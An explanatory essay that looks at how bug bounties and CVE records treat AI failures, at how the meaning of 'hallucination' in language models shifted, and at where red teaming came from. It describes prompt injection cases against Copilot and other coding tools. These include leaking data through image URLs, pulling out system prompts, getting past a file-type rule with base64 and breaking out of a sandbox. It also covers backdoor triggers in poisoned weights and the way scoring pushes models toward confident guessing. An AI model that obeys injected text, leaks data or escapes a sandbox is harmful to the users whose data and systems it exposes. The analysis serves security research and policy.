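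Bug bounties are programmes that pay outsiders to report defined kinds of flaw. To run one, a company has to decide which AI failures qualify.

### Why model failures fit the process badly

Security engineers developed vulnerability reporting for ordinary code. They expect the person reporting a flaw to be able to trigger it again, so that a programmer can find and replace the faulty component. A language model, however, may behave differently when given the same input again. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, describes a file whose name contains instructions to GitHub's coding assistant. Tenable found that the attack did not always work, partly because of the model's randomness, but still rated it a medium-severity vulnerability.

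The faulty component can also be hard to identify. In November 2026 Amazon published a CVE record for its online coding tool, Kiro Web. An attacker could plant text that an AI agent would repeat back to the user, and Kiro Web would then run commands hidden in the text. According to the record, this could happen when the agent ran on certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5. Amazon listed only Kiro Web as the affected product. Its engineers could change how Kiro Web handled the text, but the behaviour of models trained by other companies was part of the cause.

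Patches tend to block the damage and leave the underlying weakness in place. Microsoft (2025) explains how an attacker can use prompt injection to steal data. Hidden text gets the model to put private data in the address of an image, and the user's browser sends that address to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, a researcher's account of an attack reported to Microsoft in 2024, says that the exploits stopped working and that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, apparently stopped displaying links, though prompt injection itself was still possible.

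Engineers also expect a vulnerability to let an attacker cross a security boundary, such as the one between two users' accounts. A hospital assistant that emails one patient's record to another patient has clearly crossed one. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot into writing insults has overcome the model's training, but has not seen anyone else's data or gained access to another machine. Whether the model's refusals are a security boundary depends on what the developer decides to protect.

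### What 264 companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how companies make these decisions. They took 264 AI companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each one on bug bounty platforms, on the web and in the standard file where websites publish security contacts. They found 168 documents, ranging from full policies to little more than an email address.

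The other 96 companies, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Only 48 of all the companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies, although the share was 48% among companies that provide models. A policy that does not mention AI may still cover AI risks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy and still fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

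Piao and colleagues divided what the 48 policies said about AI into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance). The team also counted how often the policies placed each kind of failure in or out of scope.

| Kind of failure | Times in scope | All mentions | Share in scope |
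|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model without permission) | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 7 | 14% |

These percentages are based on a small number of companies. The share that includes hallucinations would double to 29% if just one more company included them. The paper's text also varies slightly, giving both 42% and 45% for harmful output and both 14% and 17% for hallucination. The broad ordering is more reliable than any single percentage, since a few errors would not close the gap between data access and jailbreaking.

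Piao and colleagues observe that companies usually accept failures defined by the security goal they violate, such as unauthorised access. Companies more often exclude failures with fashionable names, such as *jailbreak*, and those defined by harm outside the usual security goals. The different words also describe different events, so this pattern does not show that the wording itself affects companies' decisions. Someone who reports unauthorised access has already identified a breach, while a jailbreak may produce only rude text. To isolate the effect of the wording, a researcher would have to report the same failure to comparable companies under different names.

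The most common reason companies gave for excluding AI failures was the lack of a demonstrable security impact, which eight cited. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five that nobody could reproduce the failure consistently, four that the risk was low, and two that they could not patch it. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and partly because preventing them completely may be infeasible. Amazon saw "no clear application security impact" in failures such as hallucination.

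Some of these reasons have no basis in the older meaning of *vulnerability*. Under Shirey's 2007 definition, a flaw can be a vulnerability even if it is tolerable or nobody can repair it. Although machine learning researchers broadened *attack*, the people who write bug bounty rules have narrowed *vulnerability* to mean roughly a flaw that a company can fix and wants to hear about.

The narrower meaning is sensible for a bounty, because a company that paid for every jailbreak would keep paying for a problem it cannot eliminate. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for the AI flaws they do accept, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. A failure that is "out of scope" earns no reward under that programme, but the company may still consider it harmful.

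Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving 47 of the companies, drawn from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from journalists, researchers and the public. Content safety problems (discrimination, toxic content and misinformation) made up about 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of them as vulnerabilities.

Press coverage may account for part of this gap. Piao and colleagues point out that people who spread misinformation want attention and that journalists are likely to cover it for political reasons, whereas a company may fix a security flaw quietly. The 41% is therefore a share of publicised incidents, not a measure of harm. The 5% is low partly because more than a third of the vendors had no channel for reports of any kind. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least monitor content safety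 problems through separate reporting channels, but do not argue that companies should add them to their bug bounties.

Piao and colleagues also used archived copies of the policies to argue that companies addressed AI vulnerabilities later than academics did. At least one of their dates looks wrong. They date a note on "prompt injection" by the software company Asana to 2020 (March in one place, June in another), but Willison did not propose that name until September 2022.

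### OpenAI's two sets of rules

The CVE policy that OpenAI (2025) published in November covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. It excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", which include jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around content policies. OpenAI therefore calls these failures vulnerabilities but will not give them CVE identifiers.

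The lack of a CVE identifier is weak evidence of how OpenAI judges a flaw, because the company generally assigns identifiers only for software it distributes. A conventional security hole in the servers behind ChatGPT would usually not get one either, even if OpenAI considered it serious.

In March 2026 OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that matter "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's AI agent and gets it to do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI periodically runs private programmes for particular harms, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have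 specific remedies.

OpenAI's staff can check whether an attack meets the 50% rule, but the rule measures how reliable the attack is, not how dangerous. Suppose an attacker emails 30 people an injection meant to rob them, and it works one time in ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, yet the injection would fail OpenAI's test.

Third-party prompt injection has an attacker, a victim and possibly stolen data, so it fits the older definitions of a security problem quite well. OpenAI still put it in the safety programme, though its teams can move reports between the two programmes. An earlier OpenAI policy, which Piao and colleagues quote, said that model security issues were poorly suited to bounties because they were "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". OpenAI now rewards reports of some of these failures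 without requiring them to be security vulnerabilities, so the label matters less if a company is willing to create another category with its own budget.

### Which Copilot reports counted?

In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell publicly disputed Microsoft's decision to reject four reports about Copilot. According to the IT company TecnetOne, Russell had used direct and indirect prompt injection to reveal Copilot's system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything. He had also uploaded a forbidden type of file by encoding it in base64, which turns any file into ordinary characters, and then got Copilot to rebuild it during the session. The last report concerned running commands in Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment for executing code.

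Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to the blog HackingPassion. TecnetOne adds that the company applied its published criteria, which it calls a bug bar. Microsoft concluded that Russell had affected only his own session and had not crossed a security boundary, gained extra privileges or reached data he was not allowed to see. Microsoft's bounty terms for Copilot similarly list prompt injections that affect only the attacker among the reports that typically earn no reward.

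Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude rejected the inputs that Copilot accepted. This is good evidence against the claim that the behaviour is an unavoidable limitation of language models, although a model that rejects one input may accept a reworded version. It is a weaker reply to Microsoft, whose reasons concerned what Russell had gained. A company could reasonably decline to call a harmless failure a vulnerability, even if the failure were easy to prevent.

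Russell and Microsoft seem to have understood each other, but they disagreed about which restrictions count as security boundaries. Under Shirey's definition, that depends on the security policy, which the system's owner writes. Microsoft could therefore decide whether its limit on file types was a security rule or merely a product rule. This is normal in security, but it lets the company that receives a complaint set the standard for judging it.

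OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, partly supports Microsoft. TecnetOne reports OWASP's view that revealing a system prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. The danger comes when the prompt contains secrets or when developers rely on it to enforce security rules.

Another organisation made the opposite decision about a similar failure. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-126767 to REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree Solutions, because logged-in users could get its chat assistant to reveal its system prompt. VulnCheck reasoned that the prompt would help attackers write further injections. It gave the vulnerability a score of 4.3, based on subscores of 1.4 for impact, reflecting a low loss of confidentiality, and 2.8 for ease of exploitation. The comparison is imperfect because the two prompts may differ in value to an attacker,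 but it suggests that the label depends partly on who makes the decision, since Microsoft was judging its own product and VulnCheck was judging another company's.

Microsoft has assigned CVE identifiers to Copilot flaws that put other people's data at risk. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* explains one of them, CVE-2026-24299, using Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that has private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Copilot reads emails and shared documents, which supply the first two, so an attacker needs only a way to send information out. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain Turns the AI Assistant Into a Data Theft Partner* describes another, in which researchers combined three flaws that were not very worrying separately. Microsoft rated the combination critical, assigned it CVE-2026-42824 and issued a patch.

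Microsoft's treatment of sandbox flaws is harder to reduce to a simple rule. Knight's *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (2026) reports that researchers used a Word document to break out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Russell's commands had stayed inside the sandbox. But Microsoft had also patched a 2025 flaw that let attackers run system-level commands through Copilot's Python sandbox (Windows Report, *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched*, 2025). So how much control an attacker gains inside a sandbox may matter, as well as whether the attacker gets out.

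Researchers are still finding ways to steal data through Copilot. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more on 5 December 2026, none of which requires a click from the victim. stack.watch's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists 14 published vulnerabilities in that product so far in 2026, compared with one in 2025. The increase does not prove Copilot became less secure, since more researchers may have been looking, or Microsoft may have published flaws it would once have fixed quietly.

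### Should a model have its own CVE?

NVIDIA, which makes chips and AI software, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that models generally should not have CVE identifiers. The company says the vulnerability is usually in the application around the model or in the framework, the software that loads and runs the model. For example, some model files contain code that runs when a program opens them. An attacker can hide malicious code in such a file, but the defect is in the unsafe file format or framework, and a developer can fix it by changing either one.

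NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model has failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE identifier to help users fix it. NVIDIA says the answer to both is almost always no. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can jailbreak or copy it, so a separate CVE for each model would only repeat that fact. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for deliberately poisoned training data. If an attacker trains a language model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase, the altered weights are a particular file that users can identify and replace.

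The argument focuses on people who can do something about the problem. A hospital cannot retrain a commercial model, but it can stop its assistant from sending emails to strangers. NVIDIA also compares the model to the database in SQL injection, where the database works as designed but the application passes it unsafe text. The comparison is limited because, as David C pointed out, application developers have no fix for a language model as reliable as the one for SQL injection.

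The answer to NVIDIA's second question is also less predictable than its post suggests. Amazon's record for Kiro Web names particular models, and Russell reported that Claude rejected inputs that Copilot accepted. If models differ in this way, customers would benefit from knowing which are easier to manipulate. But a CVE record may be a poor way to tell them, because it lists products as affected or unaffected, while resistance to manipulation is a matter of degree.

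In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, the security company Palo Alto Networks agrees that attacks on models, such as poisoning, fall outside the scope of CVE, but it calls the flaws "new vulnerabilities" and wants the system for sharing information to change. Zafran, another security company, argues that problems without identifiers take longer to fix. Both companies sell security products and would benefit from a wider definition of "vulnerability", but their practical point is sound, because teams can coordinate more easily if they know they are discussing the same flaw. Some researchers would prefer a separate system for reporting AI flaws.

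MITRE's other catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), avoids some of this dispute because it lists general kinds of mistake rather than individual flaws. One entry, substantially revised in April 2025, covers images altered to fool a classifier (CWE, 2025). In 2024 CWE added prompt injection as an example of command injection, a family of mistakes in which a program treats data as a command. CWE later gave prompt injection its own entry, CWE-1427, in the same family.

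The title of CWE's entry, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, keeps the comparison with SQL. It implies that programmers could neutralise the input properly, as they can a quotation mark in SQL, but the entry says that a model often cannot distinguish malicious language in a prompt from the rest. The entry also lists training among the stages at which developers can introduce the weakness, which fits poorly with NVIDIA's view that the fault is in the surrounding software.

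The entry's guidance warns analysts that jailbreaking, and some cases of indirect prompt injection, may have a different root cause. Analysts also sometimes misclassify records. At least one of the 32 CVE records linked to the entry, for the operating system IBM i, describes a flaw unrelated to language models. Such totals can therefore give a misleading picture of the growth of prompt injection unless someone reads the records first.

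The CVE Program's published position is close to NVIDIA's. Its AI working group, which dates from August 2024 according to Zafran, drafted guidance on when flaws in AI products should receive identifiers. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) show that the group discussed prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files, and emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Board members also discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

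By July 2026 the number of flaws that AI systems were finding in other software was a more pressing concern for the CVE Program. Its forum that month reached no clear consensus on the scope of broader changes. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they discover if they supply reproducible evidence, the best available information about affected versions and, where feasible, a proposed fix. The same companies would struggle to meet those conditions for many failures of their own models.

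## Why are false statements by models called hallucinations?

The term *hallucination* came from computer vision, not from computer security or safety engineering. Researchers first used it for adding plausible detail to a blurred picture, which they wanted programs to do. In translation and summarisation, it came to mean text that did not match its source. Since chatbots became popular, most people have used it for any falsehood that a model presents as fact. Researchers still use all of these meanings, so two hallucination scores may measure different things.

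### Hallucinating faces

A face in a surveillance recording may be only a few pixels wide. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, described a program that could enlarge such a face from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128, which is 64 times as many pixels. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The program stored sharp photographs of faces together with blurred copies of them.
2. For each point in a new blurred picture, it found the stored face that looked most similar at the same point when blurred.
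3. It copied the fine detail from the sharp version of that face, such as the edge of an eyebrow.
4. It calculated the sharp picture that best agreed with both the copied detail and the blurred original.

Baker and Kanade wrote that the extra pixels were "in effect, hallucinated", and they were describing a success. With enough training examples, the program came closer to the real photograph than a standard enlargement method for almost all of 100 test faces. It did worse than the standard method on a set of mostly outdoor scenes, because it had learned only what faces look like.

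Baker and Kanade pointed out that the enlarged picture contained no new information about the person. They still expected the sharp version to make people much more confident about whether they recognised a face, and they counted this as a benefit. Today, the usual worry about chatbots is that a fluent answer makes people more confident without giving them better information.

### How the word became a complaint

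*AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) describes how computer vision researchers first valued hallucination as a way to sharpen pictures and fill in missing parts. Others later applied the word to programs that reported objects that were not in a picture. The paper traces the negative sense for language to 2017, when Koehn and Knowles observed that translation programs often produced fluent text unrelated to the input.

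The connotation of "hallucination" probably changed because the term was applied to a different task. Programs that sharpen faces and programs that translate sentences both fill gaps with whatever was common in their training examples. A plausible guess can help when a blurred photograph lacks detail, but a Spanish sentence largely determines its English translation, so a guess that departs from it is a mistake.

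The positive sense has not disappeared. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, use that phrase for claims that are not true now but could become true, such as a design for a building that nobody has built. They asked a language model 450 questions, first without and then with an instruction to explain its reasoning and state its confidence. The model produced eight valuable hallucinations each time, but the instruction reduced its total hallucinations from 124 to 101, so the valuable share rose from 6.45% to 7.92%.

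### A true statement can be a hallucination

People who study summaries usually call a statement a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the source document. Many also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor rules out. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) illustrates the difference with a Spanish sentence about a boy who jumps over a creek. A translation in which a girl jumps over a river contains intrinsic hallucinations. If the translation says the boy jumps over a large creek, "large" is an extrinsic hallucination, even if the creek really was large.

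Suppose a hospital asks a model to summarise a doctor's letter that lists paracetamol among a patient's medicines. Whether a sentence in the summary is a hallucination depends on the definition:

| Sentence in the summary | Unfaithful to the letter? | False? | False and confident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paracetamol is also called acetaminophen", which the letter does not mention | Yes | No | No |
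| "Ibuprofen is an antibiotic", copied from a mistake in the letter | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I'm not sure, but paracetamol may be an antibiotic", which the letter does not mention | Yes | Yes, though hedged | No |

The first sentence is true and possibly helpful, but it would count as an error in a test of faithfulness. That is reasonable if the reader wants to know what the other doctor wrote. The second sentence would pass the same test, even though it could mislead anyone who relied on the summary for medical facts.

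When a chatbot answers a parent's question about paracetamol, it usually has no source text to be faithful to, so researchers compare its answer with the facts. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination outside computer science before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Writers in medicine and other fields then began to define the term themselves. In 2023, searches for *hallucinate* on Dictionary.com rose by 46%.

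This change was partly the horizontal creep that Haslam describes, because the word spread to cases with no source document. But the word also stopped covering some old cases. Someone who uses *hallucination* to mean a confident falsehood would not apply it to the true sentence about acetaminophen.

### What the audits found

Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. They found about 3,750 records and read them for definitions of AI hallucination in language models, excluding other uses of the term, such as face hallucination. They collected 333 records that gave a definition or relied on one from an earlier paper. The definitions differed even within a single field. In translation, for example, one described hallucinated text as fluent but irrelevant, another as fluent but inadequate, and a third as abnormal and unrelated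 to the input.

The review probably missed some definitions. Google Scholar returned 17,000 results, which Maleki and colleagues cut to 89 by searching for two exact phrases, "AI hallucination" and "hallucination in AI". Specialists often write just "hallucination", so this search would favour papers for a general audience. Maleki and colleagues also used ChatGPT to extract the main points of the definitions, although they had read the definitions themselves.

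Venkit and colleagues (2024) audited 103 papers on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), Venkit and colleagues found that definitions of hallucination varied, and that researchers defined it differently from how the people affected experienced it.

Müller and colleagues asked 193 people to write prompts likely to provoke errors and then rate the answers from −1 to +1. The average ratings were 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for whether they could verify the sources, and 0.09 for whether the presentation was free of deception. Nobody checked the answers, so these ratings measure impressions. Still, the users seem to have been bothered more by how the models presented their answers than by factual errors, and a definition based only on false statements leaves out the presentation.

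In October 2026, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined 91 papers about text with *hallucination* in their titles, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They sorted the definitions into four groups:

| Definition of hallucination | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a source | 21% |
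| Output inconsistent with itself | 4% |

Kim and colleagues also surveyed a small sample of 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. In the audit, 23% of papers made the distinction. That figure is somewhat too low because it leaves out papers that defined hallucination as unfaithfulness or inconsistency, at least four of which made the distinction.

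Kim and colleagues also say, citing Venkit and colleagues, that the share of papers defining the term has fallen steadily since 2021. The published text of Venkit's audit gives no yearly trend. Kim's audit can't confirm the decline either, because it assigns every paper to one of four groups and has no group for papers without a definition. There is good evidence that papers define the term differently, but the claim that the share defining it has fallen needs better support.

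### How a definition changes the score

Kim and colleagues want to reserve *hallucination* for confident errors and divide these into two kinds. If a model gets a question wrong, they ask it again with different wording, instructions and randomness settings. If it ever answers correctly, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a psychological experiment in which people say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. If the model is always wrong, they call the error a confabulation, unless the model expresses doubt at least once. In that case they call it uncertainty and don't count it as hallucination.

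They tried this on two fairly small models, using factual questions. Of the questions the models got wrong, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% confabulations and 2% uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and uncertainty rose to 32%. The share of errors counted as hallucinations therefore dropped from 98% to 68%, although the models and the original questions were the same.

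One weakness of this scheme is that it labels questions rather than individual replies. If a model confidently gave a parent the wrong dose but expressed doubt when asked differently, the error would still count as uncertainty, even though the parent asked only once and saw only the confident answer.

The category of semantic illusions may also include lucky guesses. A model that guesses correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts. For the typical question that Kim and colleagues classified as a semantic illusion, the models answered only 13% to 17% of the rewordings correctly, which is weak evidence that they knew the answer.

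Distinguishing semantic illusions from confabulations helps predict which errors engineers can correct. Seven detection methods that rely on a model's uncertainty led to corrections for about 30% of the semantic illusions they caught, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. An engineer who saw only a combined hallucination score would miss this difference.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues (2025) explain hallucination as a predictable result of how developers train and score models. Müller and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that a model that learns to predict text will inevitably make some confident errors, and the usual scoring then rewards it for guessing. The first claim is plausible because some facts, such as a person's birthday, can't be inferred from the person's name. A model that rarely or never saw the birthday in training can learn what birthdays look like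 without learning that one, so any date it produces will look as plausible as the right one.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 questions out of 1,000 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it says "I don't know" to the rest, it scores 600 and makes no false statements. If it guesses, it scores about 640 and makes about 360 false statements. A developer who chooses models by their scores will prefer the one that guesses.

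A penalty for wrong answers can make "I don't know" score better than a guess. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and "I don't know" earns zero, then a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The model should therefore answer only if *p* is above 50% when the penalty is one point, or above 75% when it is three.

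The experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this account, because the models expressed doubt much more often when given an instruction inviting them to. It does not show that scoring caused their earlier confidence, because they could also have learned it from text on the internet, where people seldom say what they don't know.

Whether hallucination is avoidable also depends on the definition. Müller and colleagues describe a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the correct output as a hallucination, so "I don't know" would be one whenever an answer exists. Under Kim's definition, a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would not be useful.

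### Objections to the word

A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room. Berberette and colleagues cite an argument by Smith and colleagues (2023) that anyone who says a language model hallucinates must also believe that it perceives. Maleki and colleagues describe a similar objection from *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, where Østergaard and a co-author argued that a model has no senses and that its errors come from its data and prompts rather than from the absence of a stimulus.

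One reply is that people often borrow a word without borrowing the theory behind it. People have spoken of computer *memory* for decades, and few conclude that computers remember the way humans do. The comparison to human hallucination also fits fairly well when a program that describes photographs reports an object that isn't in the picture. Berberette and colleagues say only that the word may mislead people who take it too literally, and they don't give an example of someone who did.

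Østergaard also objects that the word stigmatises people with mental illness, especially schizophrenia, by linking their symptoms to the faults of a machine. It could do so even if engineers intended no insult, and even though hallucinations have other causes, including epilepsy, migraine and drugs. But nobody in this exchange has measured the effect. Researchers could, for example, test whether people who read about AI hallucinations become more wary of patients who hallucinate.

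The word may also excuse the company that made the model. People don't usually blame someone for hallucinating, and the sentence "the chatbot hallucinated" leaves out whoever trained the chatbot and decided to sell it. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) mentions a lawyer who faced possible sanctions after using ChatGPT to draft a legal document, in which it invented a precedent. The word evidently did not excuse the lawyer, but a single case can't show whether it made people less inclined to blame OpenAI.

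The explanation by Kalai and colleagues supports a further objection, that *hallucination* makes a normal product of training sound like a malfunction. The word suggests an interruption of otherwise sound thinking, but a language model produces both the right birthday and the wrong one by the same process of predicting the next token. Defenders of the word can reply that a normal product of training may still be a defect for the user, as a badly designed brake is even when it is built exactly to plan.

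The last two objections have different implications for blame. A company could use the claim that errors are normal to argue that nobody is at fault. That argument is weaker under Kalai's account, because people choose how to score models and could score them differently.

### What the alternatives imply

Most of the terms proposed to replace "hallucination" also suggest a cause. In one example, Berberette and colleagues asked Meta's LLaMA-2 to describe detritivores, animals that eat dead matter, and then asked for a citation. The model named an article that did not exist and summarised it.

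Berberette and colleagues call this *source amnesia*, psychologists' term for remembering a fact but forgetting where one learned it. The term implies that the model once had a source for its description, but the model may instead have combined many texts, none of which was the source. The researchers also suggest that a *recency effect* explains why GPT-4 correctly identified 17,077 as prime in March 2023 but labeled it not prime in June. They admit this is speculation, since OpenAI had not disclosed what had changed, and a term that names a cause can easily imply more than is known.

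*Confabulation* is a more popular choice. In medicine, it means producing false memories without intending to deceive, often after brain damage. Applied to the invented article, it suggests that the model lacked a fact and filled the gap. NIST's 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI uses the word for confidently stated false content in general. The term does not imply perception, but it still compares a fault in a machine to a symptom in a patient, so it does not answer the objection about stigma.

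Researchers disagree about what *confabulation* means, and even two papers co-written by Yarin Gal define it differently. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, which they detect by asking the same question repeatedly. Kim and colleagues use it for questions that a model never gets right. If a model gave a wrong answer twice and the right one on the third attempt, the wrong answers could be confabulations under Farquhar's definition but not under Kim's.

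Kim and colleagues report that about 40% of the people Venkit and colleagues surveyed preferred *fabrication*. Maleki and colleagues favour *fact fabrication*, which they say avoids the negative connotations of *hallucination*. The word *fabrication* avoids the comparison with illness, but it may suggest that the model or its maker meant to deceive, because a scientist who fabricates data commits fraud. For the cause of the errors, Maleki and colleagues propose *stochastic parroting*. The term fits a model that repeats a common myth better than one that invents an article.

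Hicks and colleagues (2024) prefer *bullshit*, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas the bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. They argue that a language model is indifferent to truth and doesn't misperceive anything. On this view, a model's true statements are bullshit too, because it produces them in the same way. *Bullshit* fits Kalai's account of training better than *hallucination* does, since it doesn't treat errors as interruptions.

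*Indifferent* may be too strong, however. Developers do train models to give accurate answers, and Müller and colleagues cite evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely their answers are to be right. Kim and colleagues found that methods using a model's internal state detected confabulations better than methods using only its output text. If the internal state contains information about whether an answer is wrong, part of the problem may be that this information doesn't reach the user. Frankfurt was also describing an attitude, and it is doubtful that models have attitudes.

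The term *factual error* is harder to misread because it implies nothing about the cause. But it does not cover the true sentence that a model added to the doctor's letter, so researchers who study summaries would still need another term.

### Does the name affect trust or blame?

To find out, a researcher could show people the same false answer and tell some that the model hallucinated, others that it fabricated the answer, and others that it made an error. The researcher would then ask how much they trusted the model and whom they blamed. None of the audits and critiques above made this comparison. They provide good evidence that the word's meaning changed and that researchers define it inconsistently, but much less evidence of how the word affects the public.

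The experiment by Nahar and colleagues resembles such a test but isn't one. They showed 419 people in the United States questions with answers from ChatGPT. Each person saw six accurate answers, six with subtle falsehoods and six with obvious ones. About half also saw a warning that the responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

People who saw the warning rated the false answers as less accurate, but their ratings of the true answers did not change significantly. They also clicked "dislike" more often, while the warning had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared answers. The warning affected the accuracy ratings much less than the degree of falsehood did.

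The warning did not contain the word *hallucination*, and the other group saw no warning. The experiment therefore measured the effect of telling people that answers may be wrong, which a notice could do without using that word. Nahar and colleagues also got the false answers by asking ChatGPT to play a game in which it made things up. They called these answers hallucinations, although the model was following instructions.

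## What does red teaming mean when the target is a language model?

Red-teaming a plan originally meant playing the role of its opponent. In computer security, the term came to mean staging a realistic break-in, partly to find out whether the defenders would notice. When an AI company says it red-teamed a language model, it usually means people or programs tried to get the model to produce harmful or unwanted output. Somebody still plays the adversary, but there is often no defender, and the attempts may not resemble anything a real adversary would do.

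### Where the colours came from

During the Cold War, the American research organisation RAND ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours further back, to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The game is a plausible ancestor, but the matching colours don't show that American planners took theirs from Prussia, since red was also the obvious colour for the Soviet Union. The two accounts are compatible, because the colours can be older than the phrase.

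Red teams later took on a role that didn't require an enemy, such as asking what would happen if a view everyone in their own organization shared were wrong. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon set up red teams to challenge its own thinking, and a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question the assumptions behind a plan. Israel had done something similar decades earlier. Its analysts had agreed before the 1973 war that Arab troop movements posed no threat, and after the war it created a unit to challenge such judgments.

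In computer security, the US National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to look for weaknesses in classified systems. A modern exercise may combine hacking with deceptive emails and an attempt to walk into the building. Khlaaf says the purpose is to test realistically whether an organisation can detect and respond to an attack. At a hospital, the red team might trick a nurse into revealing a password and use it to change a dose in the drug table. The team would then report how it got the password, how long the security staff took to notice the change, and whether they restored the right dose.

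### How the term reached language models

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an influential early proposal for red teaming in AI, urged developers to use the practice to find "security vulnerabilities and safety issues". It described a red team as a group that attacks an organisation's systems and practices, with an "optional" blue team to respond. It also counted CleverHans, a software library for generating adversarial examples, as a step towards red teaming, although a researcher can run it alone against a model on a laptop.

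By 2020 a growing number of AI companies had red teams. Policy researchers still used "red teaming" to mean searching for flaws in plans or organisations as well as in technical systems.

The 2022 papers that applied red teaming to language models were narrower. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) replaced the human testers with a second model, which wrote questions for the chatbot under test. A classifier then picked out the chatbot's offensive answers. The method also found leaks of private training data.

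Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, used people instead. Working at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, they defined red teaming as probing a model for harmful output and then updating the model to avoid it. They recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to "make the AI behave badly". Each attack went roughly as follows:

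1. The worker wrote a short description of the planned attack.
2. The worker talked to the chatbot, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the chatbot offered two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one.
3. The worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.
4. The researchers used the workers' choices to train a second model, which scored replies for harmlessness. They then used those scores to train or filter other versions of the chatbot.

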